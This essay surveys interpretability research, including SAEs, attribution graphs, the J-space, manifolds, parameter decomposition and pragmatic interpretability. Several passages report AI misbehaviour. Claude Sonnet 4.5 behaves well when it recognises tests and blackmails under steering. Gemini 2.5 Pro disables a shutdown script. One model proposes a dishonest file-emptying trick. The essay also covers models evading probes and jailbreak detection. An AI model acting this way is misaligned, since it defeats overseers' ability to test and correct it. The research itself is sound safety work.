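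*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model outputs "Austin". It could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow such a sentence.

The graph contained both a path through Texas and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. On the first path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together activated features that promote "Austin".

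The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

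The swap is the most convincing of these tests. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento, so some step involving the state must affect the answer. The suppression tests are a bit weaker because they set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. The way the researchers intervened also guaranteed some of the predicted effects on features in earlier layers, so they rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

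They also found that the model can plan a rhyme in advance. When they asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. This surprised them, because they had expected the model to choose its rhyme only on reaching the end of that line. Suppressing "rabbit" before the second line began led the model to write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder had no features for those words.

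### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They didn't draw these prompts at random, and "satisfying" was their own judgement, so the figure is only a rough guide. They counted a prompt as a success if they learned something interesting about it, and they say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

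Part of the rest is in the error nodes. The largest Haiku transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. Without any corrections, the replacement model can go badly wrong. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best one chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so this was a fairly hard test.)

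The replacement model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt because the error nodes correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. This would happen even with a poor transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

An error node also has no links leading into it, so a trace that reaches one stops there. If the transcoder had missed the step from Dallas to Texas, the Texas features might appear to receive their input from an error node. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, also from the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the words of the prompt. The rest starts at error nodes.

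Even a graph without errors could describe the wrong mechanism. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They also describe a prompt on which features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this into a single early step, which makes the graph easier to read, but the graph may no longer show what the original model does.

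The original graphs also show what information attention moved, but not why the heads attended where they did. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added an account of this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). By then, other researchers could make their own graphs, because Anthropic had released the software for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The website Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

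Incremental engineering is supposed to work this way, with researchers finding a gap and someone filling it, but it's less clear that they are improving the right units. Transcoders did much better than neurons in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, but Arora and colleagues' later results for neurons cast doubt on that advantage. Lindsey and colleagues also don't expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best units in the long run.

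### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in the prompts that users send to a chatbot. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step towards understanding models, they should already make some useful task easier. The test used activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different harmless requests, so a detector that had learned superficial patterns should have failed on it.

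Their baseline was an ordinary linear probe. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the new prompts.

A detector using the single best SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but on the new jailbreaks it was clearly worse than a probe that could use the full activations. The team had expected a few meaningful features to generalise better than such a probe. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

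They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. On the new prompts this reduced performance by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAEs trained further on chat data, so the SAE failed to reconstruct some of the information the probe needed.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the dataset. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed this because an SAE feature for question marks separated the two groups so well. They then cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the probe's near-perfect score may be partly due to the SAE.

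In parallel work, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with simple baselines on many datasets and found that the SAE probes had little advantage. They could also detect spurious patterns in data without SAEs. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say that promising results misled them at first: "when we tried hard to find a strong baseline method, the improvements would disappear". Smith and colleagues cite similarly disappointing results in steering models and removing knowledge from them. Their team gave SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

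Some earlier results had been better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model that scores answers, and stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when there were few labelled examples. But each study covered a single case, and not all compared SAEs with strong alternatives.

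Defenders of SAEs usually argue that they should be judged on discovery rather than detection. To train a probe for harmful intent, researchers must already know that they want to find harmful intent, whereas an SAE is supposed to show them things they didn't think of. Lindsey and colleagues make this argument for circuit tracing. They say that coming up with the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes. Their rhyme-planning result supports the argument, since they had expected to find something else.

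I think this is a good reason not to judge SAEs by probing alone, but it isn't yet evidence that they are better at discovery. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't register their guesses in advance or run a blinded comparison. A fair test would give two teams the same unfamiliar model, let only one team use SAEs, and count what each finds.

A second defence is that SAEs are still improving. Smith and colleagues partly accept this, writing that it is extremely hard to tell the fundamental flaws from the fixable ones. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done worse than the probe. Or it might be such a combination, but their SAEs failed to learn those concepts. The first explanation is a reason to change methods, and the second is a reason to train better SAEs. The experiment can't show which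 is right because nobody knows what features a perfect SAE would find, and this is the best argument in the episode for wanting some theory.

### The J-space

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) described a method that starts with the words in the model's vocabulary instead of learning a list of features. For each word, the method looks for the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say it, immediately or later.

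To find these directions, they measured how a small change to the stream h at layer ℓ and position t affects the stream in the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation by J and then applies the model's usual final step for turning activations into words, which gives a ranked list of words. Because J is an average, the list favours words that the model could say in many contexts over those that happen to follow from the activation in one particular prompt. Typically only about 25 of the directions are active at once, and the J-space is the set of activations that can be made by combining so few directions.

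Their main experiment resembles the Dallas example. They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and in its middle layers the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed to "6".

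They repeated this on 50 prompts that each needed one unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the new correct answer on 54% of them in Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer.

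This improves on the Dallas example because it reports a success rate over a set of prompts and doesn't need a transcoder with millions of features. It is also narrower, because the prompts all had a known intermediate step and the basic J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. An outside explainer, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model.

Most of what a model represents lies outside the J-space, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Yet the J-space can have a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers also represented the unspoken concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Only about 10–15% of the variance in these representations lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping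 the remainder changed it on 28%. When they held the J-space part fixed while swapping the remainder, the answer changed on only 6%.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a 2026 frontier model all these methods together explain. These results show that explained variance wouldn't be a sufficient measure, because an SAE can explain 71% of the variance and still miss most of the true features, and a part that carries 10% of the variance can control the answer.

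Some tasks depend much more than others on the part of a model that researchers can read. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions and on judging the sentiment of a text hardly changed. According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

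The J-lens can therefore miss information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue text with lines of a fixed width. To break its lines in the right place, the model needs some record of how many characters a line contains, but no number appeared in the J-lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where the line ended. When they asked the model for the line's length instead, numbers appeared in the J-lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

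## What are the right parts to divide a network into?

The J-lens finds only directions that correspond to words, so it can miss a line length that the model stores in some other form. Other tools can also miss things, because each relies on an assumption about what a network's parts are. An audit of neurons assumes that the parts are neurons, while an SAE assumes that they are directions and that only a few are active at once.

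Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. A mistake in the first step can go unnoticed in the other two. For example, someone who sawed a car into equal cubes could correctly describe what is in every cube without learning how the brakes work.

Using the tools doesn't test their assumptions either. An SAE produces a list of directions from any activations, whether or not the network computes with directions. Low reconstruction error isn't enough to validate the list. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a large enough SAE could have one item for every data point, which would make it accurate and extremely sparse but explain nothing. The list also depends on the text used to train the SAE. SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lacked a good item for refusing harmful requests,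 while SAEs trained on chats had one. The model was the same in both cases, so at least one of the lists was incomplete.

### Splitting and absorption

A small SAE may have one feature for cats, while a larger one has separate features for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons. Researchers call this feature splitting and disagree about whether it is a problem. The larger SAE could be a more detailed description of the same network. But then the number of features in a model depends on the size of the SAE, which is awkward if features are supposed to be the network's own parts.

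Feature absorption is more clearly a fault. Suppose a model represents the word "elephant" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for words beginning with "e" and one for elephants. If an SAE has an item for each direction, both items are active on this word with value 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the elephant item instead represents the sum, which has length √2, the other item can stay inactive. The reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The SAE then has an item that responds to words beginning with "e", except "elephant".

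*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves a more general version. When one feature is a special case of another, more absorption can steadily lower the penalty while reconstruction stays perfect. This is a strong argument against relying on more computing power alone, because better training on the same objective would produce more absorption. Absorption also makes labels misleading, because the "e" item does not activate on a word that fits its label.

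In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. Adding some features from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved it, so the smaller SAE's list was incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the directions the first had learned. Many of the larger SAE's features were combinations of features from a smaller one, so they could be divided further. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for different units or choosing the SAE size that suits the task.

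### Circles and curves

SAEs also assume that each part is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) looks for exceptions. A two-dimensional representation might only be a combination of two ordinary features. These could vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or never occur together, like breeds of dog. The paper therefore counts a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift would split it in either of these ways. A circle passes this test because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possibilities for its vertical position.

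They grouped SAE directions that pointed in similar ways and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of 49 and Llama 29. Moving the representation to another day's place on the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average shifted the answer nearly as much as replacing the entire activation, at least in early layers. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

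*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-understood curve. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model has to count characters, compare the count with the width, and determine whether the next word fits.

The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Replacing the model's position in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. A simple linear probe could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

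The curve makes it easier to compare the character count with the line width. Both can be pictured as arrows of equal length around part of a circle, with angles proportional to the counts. The dot product of two such arrows depends only on the angle between them, so an attention head can rotate one set of arrows by a fixed amount to make the current count best match the width when, for instance, five characters are left. This works for any line width. If the model stored each count as a single number, the product of count and width would grow with both and would not peak near the end of the line. The actual curve is more complicated than a circle, and several heads with different rotations together estimate the remaining space.

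Ten SAE-like features, each covering a range of counts, also describe the curve quite well. Two or three are active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The features are easier to discover, and they used them to find the curve. But breaking one curve into ten pieces and then tracing the connections between them adds what they call a "complexity tax".

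### How SAEs break up a curve

Goodfire made a broader case for curves in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026), written for that series, describes two ways SAEs could represent a manifold. In what the paper calls capture, a small fixed group of items would act as coordinates for the whole shape. The items could also "tile" the shape, with different items covering different regions.

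In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that five SAE designs usually did something in between. The items covered overlapping regions, and reconstructing a shape took many more items than the shape had dimensions. On the curve for years, some items responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Someone reading the labels one at a time could easily miss that the items belonged together. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists 23 SAE items that reconstruct a manifold of words rhyming with "-ore". Their labels include words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history, and the sides of triangles.

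*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) suggests a reason for this. In a toy experiment, SAEs slightly reduced their loss by covering a circle with more items, each active less often. A larger SAE could then use its extra capacity to describe a common curve in finer detail and leave rare features unlearned.

Researchers can try to put the pieces back together. Bhalla and colleagues grouped items that tended to fire together or to exclude each other. This recovered known manifolds for colour and temperature and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. In their comparison, grouping items by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly. Bhalla and colleagues call their own method a workaround, because items that belong to several manifolds make the groups less distinct.

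### Is the weekday circle really a circle?

Drawing a smooth curve through the seven weekday points doesn't show that the model uses the space between them. Wurgaft and colleagues, in Goodfire's series, moved activations along the weekday ring and found that the model's predictions changed smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that this smoothness depends on the layer at which one intervenes. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, close to the output, the change was smooth. At layer 2, the effect changed little near each day and then jumped somewhere between one day and the next.

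They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps. One candidate was time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the representation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw such shifts too, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in another direction moved it by one to two hours.

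Uncertainty between two days also left the gaps unfilled, mostly moving activations towards the centre of the ring. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. However, days are discrete, so they may be a poor guide to concepts that vary continuously. In a small Goodfire model that predicts pictures of a car in a valley, shifting activations along a fitted curve moved the car smoothly, while following a straight path between the same points garbled the picture or made the car jump.

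Models also might not use the weekday circle for arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can represent cyclic concepts in a circle without using that circle to compute the answer.

### What is left of the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis has taken more than one form. In the refined form that Sharkey and colleagues describe, concepts combine by adding their vectors, and a stronger concept has a longer vector. An earlier form also required each concept to have a single direction. The curves refute that requirement but not the rest of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat space with few dimensions.

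Bhalla and colleagues write the more general version as

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where each m is a position on some manifold, each f places that manifold in the space of activations, and only a few terms are present at once. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the old hypothesis.

The generalisation makes the hypothesis harder to test. With no limit on the shapes, a researcher could fit a manifold to almost any cloud of points, and only the claims about addition and sparsity could still be proved wrong. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope. Even the general version probably doesn't hold for every network, since Sharkey and colleagues cite networks in which some concepts are not linear at all.

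### Dividing the weights instead

Directions and manifolds both describe activations. But activations are what a network computes with, and the weights do much of the computing. Parameter decomposition therefore divides the weights. In its current form, it writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Applied to an activation h, this gives

Wh = Σ u_c (v_c · h)

so each component measures how much of one direction is present in h and writes a proportional amount in another direction.

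The sum alone doesn't determine the parts. In an MLP's first matrix, for example, the incoming weights of each neuron already form a component of this kind, and infinitely many other divisions give the same total. The method therefore makes three demands:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

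Without the last demand, one could call the entire network a single component and declare the job finished.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which estimates how much each component contributes to the output. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took up a thousand times as much memory as the network itself. The method was also sensitive to its settings, and researchers applied it only to toy models.

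*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation this takes by using small components like those in the formula. A separate network gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. The less important a component is, the more this can shrink it, from no change at g = 1 to complete removal at g = 0. The method worked on slightly larger models, and other researchers later applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

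The random numbers are used to test whether components are really unnecessary. Suppose component A raises a word's score by 5 and component B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. A test that always removed them together would make both wrongly appear unnecessary.

Random removal can still miss rare combinations of components whose removal damages the output, because there are thousands of components. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore search deliberately for the combinations whose removal does the most damage. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the largest model that any version of the method has decomposed in full, apart from the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back. This produced about 10,000 working components, and the model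 needed an average of 205 of them per token. Some components spanned several attention heads, which has been hard to handle with other methods.

With all its components in place, the decomposed model did as well as the original had after 82% of its training. That figure fell to 8–12% when only the components marked as important were used. An SAE inserted into a single layer of GPT-4 had scored 10% on this measure, although the two models may not be comparable. The components only partly passed the removal test. The output stayed fairly close to the original when the search for harmful combinations ran for 20 steps, but changed drastically at 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be desirable, but they still need to specify how much robustness is enough.

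In the main comparison, the components preserved performance better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But the transcoders had been trained on a different objective, and this clear lead disappeared when the objectives matched. Some components also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative. These components are much like the neurons with two "poles" in Cammarata's audit, which deals with nearly 500 times as many parameters.

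### Choosing between the candidates

| Unit | What it assumes | Evidence in its favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The network's own units are meaningful | Descriptions predict most strong activations fairly well | They don't cover the residual stream |
| Directions | Each concept has one direction, and concepts add | Swapping Texas for California changes the capital | Splitting and absorption |
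| Manifolds | Related values lie on a curve or surface | Changing the character count moves the line break | A fitted curve may pass through empty space |
| Weight components | Each input needs only a few mechanisms | They recover known mechanisms in toy models | The largest model has 67 million parameters |

Some of these units are compatible. A full account of line-breaking might use a curve to describe the count and weight components to describe the operations that rotate that curve. Goodfire researchers have recently argued for neurons, manifolds and weight components, so these units don't belong to opposing schools of thought.

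When two units compete, a useful experiment tests a case where they predict different results. The weekday experiments are a good model because a continuous ring and seven separate states predict different behaviour between the days. The character count deserves the same test, since Gurnee and colleagues inserted averages from counts the model had seen, which doesn't test the space between them. Someone could fit the curve using only multiples of ten and insert the point for 45. If the curve is right, the model should break lines as if it had counted 45 characters, whereas with only a few separate states its behaviour should jump from one to the next.

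A fair comparison of all four methods would need a test that none of them is optimized for. Researchers could use English prose to divide the same small model in each of the four ways, fix the parts and their descriptions, and then predict what happens when they remove particular parts while the model reads computer code. They would have to allow each method the same total length of description, since a long enough list can fit almost anything. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that descriptions based on activations make it hard to predict behaviour on a new kind of text. If they are right, weight components should give the best predictions. The methods could also tie, because different explanations can sometimes fit the same network equally well.

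## Can interpretability be useful without full understanding?

Researchers haven't settled what a network's parts are, but they can already do some useful things with a model's internals. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues based a strategy on this in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and was disappointed with its own progress and the field's. It now picks a practical problem first and uses whatever method solves it. The team calls this pragmatic interpretability, as distinct from ambitious interpretability, which seeks a full and faithful account of a network.

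The team's overall aim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, should turn out well. Nobody can experiment on AGI yet, so they recommend working on stand-ins:

1. Choose a "North Star", a goal that would matter for future systems, such as stopping models from acting differently when someone tests them.
2. Find a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would be real evidence of progress towards that goal.
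3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering.
4. Develop something more complicated only if those fail, and compare it with them.

A project may also start from curiosity, but they suggest stopping after about two weeks to see whether it has produced a testable prediction.

The team still welcomes complicated methods if they perform best on a proxy task, but it regrets having judged its SAEs for so long by reconstruction error and sparsity. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024 because he couldn't tell what a better score was good for. He learned more from the practical tests, in which simple probes outperformed SAEs.

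### What the case studies found

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model is misaligned if it pursues things its developers don't want, and on Anthropic's existing tests the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But Sonnet had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference in activations between two prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Subtracting this difference from its activations while the model ran raised the rate to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this subtraction. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the testing report released with the model, has a section on the method.

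It's less clear what the 8% measures. The subtracted vector might contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened, but they also report that several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. The result therefore depends on the choice of vector as well as the model.

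In another case, the researchers didn't need access to the model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem too early. The terminal also contained a shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that this behaviour, which looks like self-preservation, came from confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

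Three student projects that the team supervised did use internals:

- **Controlling what fine-tuning teaches.** The researchers trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training.
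- **What reasoning training adds.** A model trained to reason differed from its original version mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The original could backtrack well once someone had written "Wait" for it. The researchers therefore let the original write and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.
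- **Recognising names.** While studying false answers with SAEs, the researchers came across features that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with them made the model invent answers, or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

The third project shows that SAEs can still find features nobody had set out to find. The second shows how a project can start from curiosity and end in a test that could have failed.

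### Gao's case for ambition

Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, published a defence of the ambitious programme a few days later. He gives two main reasons to want understanding even when an easier method works.

First, mechanistic understanding makes diagnosis easier. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but each attempt reveals little and the values may be misleading. A debugger shows what the program is doing at every step, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when it is unclear whether a model is hiding its real aims.

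His other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works can check whether that reason still holds for a new model. If they know only that the method scored well, they may not discover a problem until it fails.

Gao also disputes that the ambitious programme has stalled. A circuit published in 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. For behaviours of similar complexity, his team's sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The new circuits also pass a somewhat stricter test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over ordinary training text instead of over examples of the task.

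This is real progress, but the team had trained the models to have simple circuits. Gao accepts that this makes the comparison harder and guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models. He also writes that every current method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure improvement, though it is also a sign of how far away full understanding is.

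One reply to Gao questioned the goal, arguing that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind and that even one perfectly certain answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network. If the goal is only to get more reliable answers than simple methods give, it starts to look like pragmatic interpretability with a longer deadline. That seems largely right, but a longer deadline can matter a lot because it determines which projects continue after their first disappointing results.

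### Does the metric crowd out understanding?

In 2026 another critic called the pragmatic strategy a trap. Research on internals has to compete on the same measure with black-box methods, which look only at inputs and outputs and take fewer resources. The research that survives is then whatever improves the score, even if it teaches researchers nothing about the model, and a real discovery may not improve any score. The critic thinks researchers should commit either to understanding or to the metric, because those who attempt both will end up pursuing only the metric.

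A proxy task can itself test understanding. Nanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. They admit that the second group had training data containing some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the exercise was a clever text search. They also say that a new method has to beat the alternatives, while an insight may only need to make a surprising prediction that turns out to be right, as with the features for familiar names.

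This answers the claim that the two aims can't coexist, but the critic still has a point about time. Lindsey's team spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before it found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the chatbot's usual character. Nanda and colleagues concede that the project might have gone nowhere had it begun with proxy tasks. It's awkward for a strategy built on proxy tasks that its leading example, the Sonnet work, also began without one, when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Nanda and colleagues credit these successes to the team's good judgement and its early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

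### Interpretability in system cards and products

Developers now routinely use these tools to assess models before release. In February 2026 Anthropic tried using attribution graphs and SAE features in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a larger application, which the online summary *White-Box Interpretability* describes. An automated system searched transcripts from the model's training for feature activations above the 99th percentile. In one transcript the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active on words such as "dishonest".

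A search like this can turn up misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for. It doesn't show that the model felt guilty, or that the feature affected what the model did. If the model had already written "dishonest", a search for that word might have found the same transcript. The features would add more when the text looked innocent.

Probes are also used in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a group at Google added them to live Gemini services. Their main advantage is that they need little extra computation, because they reuse activations that the model has to compute anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which studies defences against jailbreaks, calculates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier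 needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. On a fixed set of jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, probes were about as robust as classifiers fine-tuned for the purpose. Attackers who adapt to a probe could be harder to stop.

SAEs have also had at least one commercial use. Goodfire announced in October 2025 that it had put SAE probes into production with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information. Google DeepMind calls the result an interesting counterpoint to its own, although the SAE was outperformed on English-only data.

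Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and used probes to train a model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, to make fewer false claims in long answers. A larger model with web search can check such claims, but running it on every attempt during training is expensive. So they had Gemini 2.5 Pro label a set of examples and trained four probes on Gemma's activations to predict the labels. One probe finds the factual claims in a text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma can keep, withdraw or correct it. The other two probes score withdrawals and corrections, and these scores become part of the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored responses more likely.

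With the whole system running, and the probes choosing the best of 32 attempts at each repair, false claims fell by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 come from training Gemma to make fewer mistakes in the first place, 13 from repairing individual claims, and 35 from inserting the repairs into the text as Gemma writes, after which it makes fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer. Gemma without this training, but with the same monitoring and its own inserted repairs, reduced false claims by about 31%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the monitor and doesn't depend on using features as rewards.

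Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, against an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The probes also beat an obvious black-box alternative. When Prasad and colleagues had Gemma grade its own repairs in writing and picked the best of 256 by those grades, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than when they used the probes to pick. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that its written grades didn't reflect.

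In use, the monitor caught only 56% of the false claims, and Gemma mishandled 42% of those caught. Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the final results, so a mistake it made in both could go unnoticed, although the researchers checked some labels by hand. A model trained against a probe may also learn to evade the probe. To make this harder, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. This seems to have worked, but they warn that more training might change that. They also don't know why inserting repairs improves the rest of an answer, although this effect accounts for more than half of the 58%. They suspect that the repairs change how the model represents the subject as it processes them.

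### Do the results carry over to different models?

All of this is evidence about the models that the researchers tested. The pragmatic strategy also needs the results to hold for later models, and a high score doesn't always show that they will. Nanda and colleagues warn about a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". If every lie in the benchmark comes with an admission, a detector of admissions and a detector of lies will both get a perfect score. The score then can't show which one a researcher has, and only the detector of lies will catch a model that lies without admitting it.

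Adding silent lies to the benchmark would distinguish the two, but someone has to think of that difference before it matters. Gao's argument is strongest here, because a researcher who knew what the detector was reading would know which cases to worry about.

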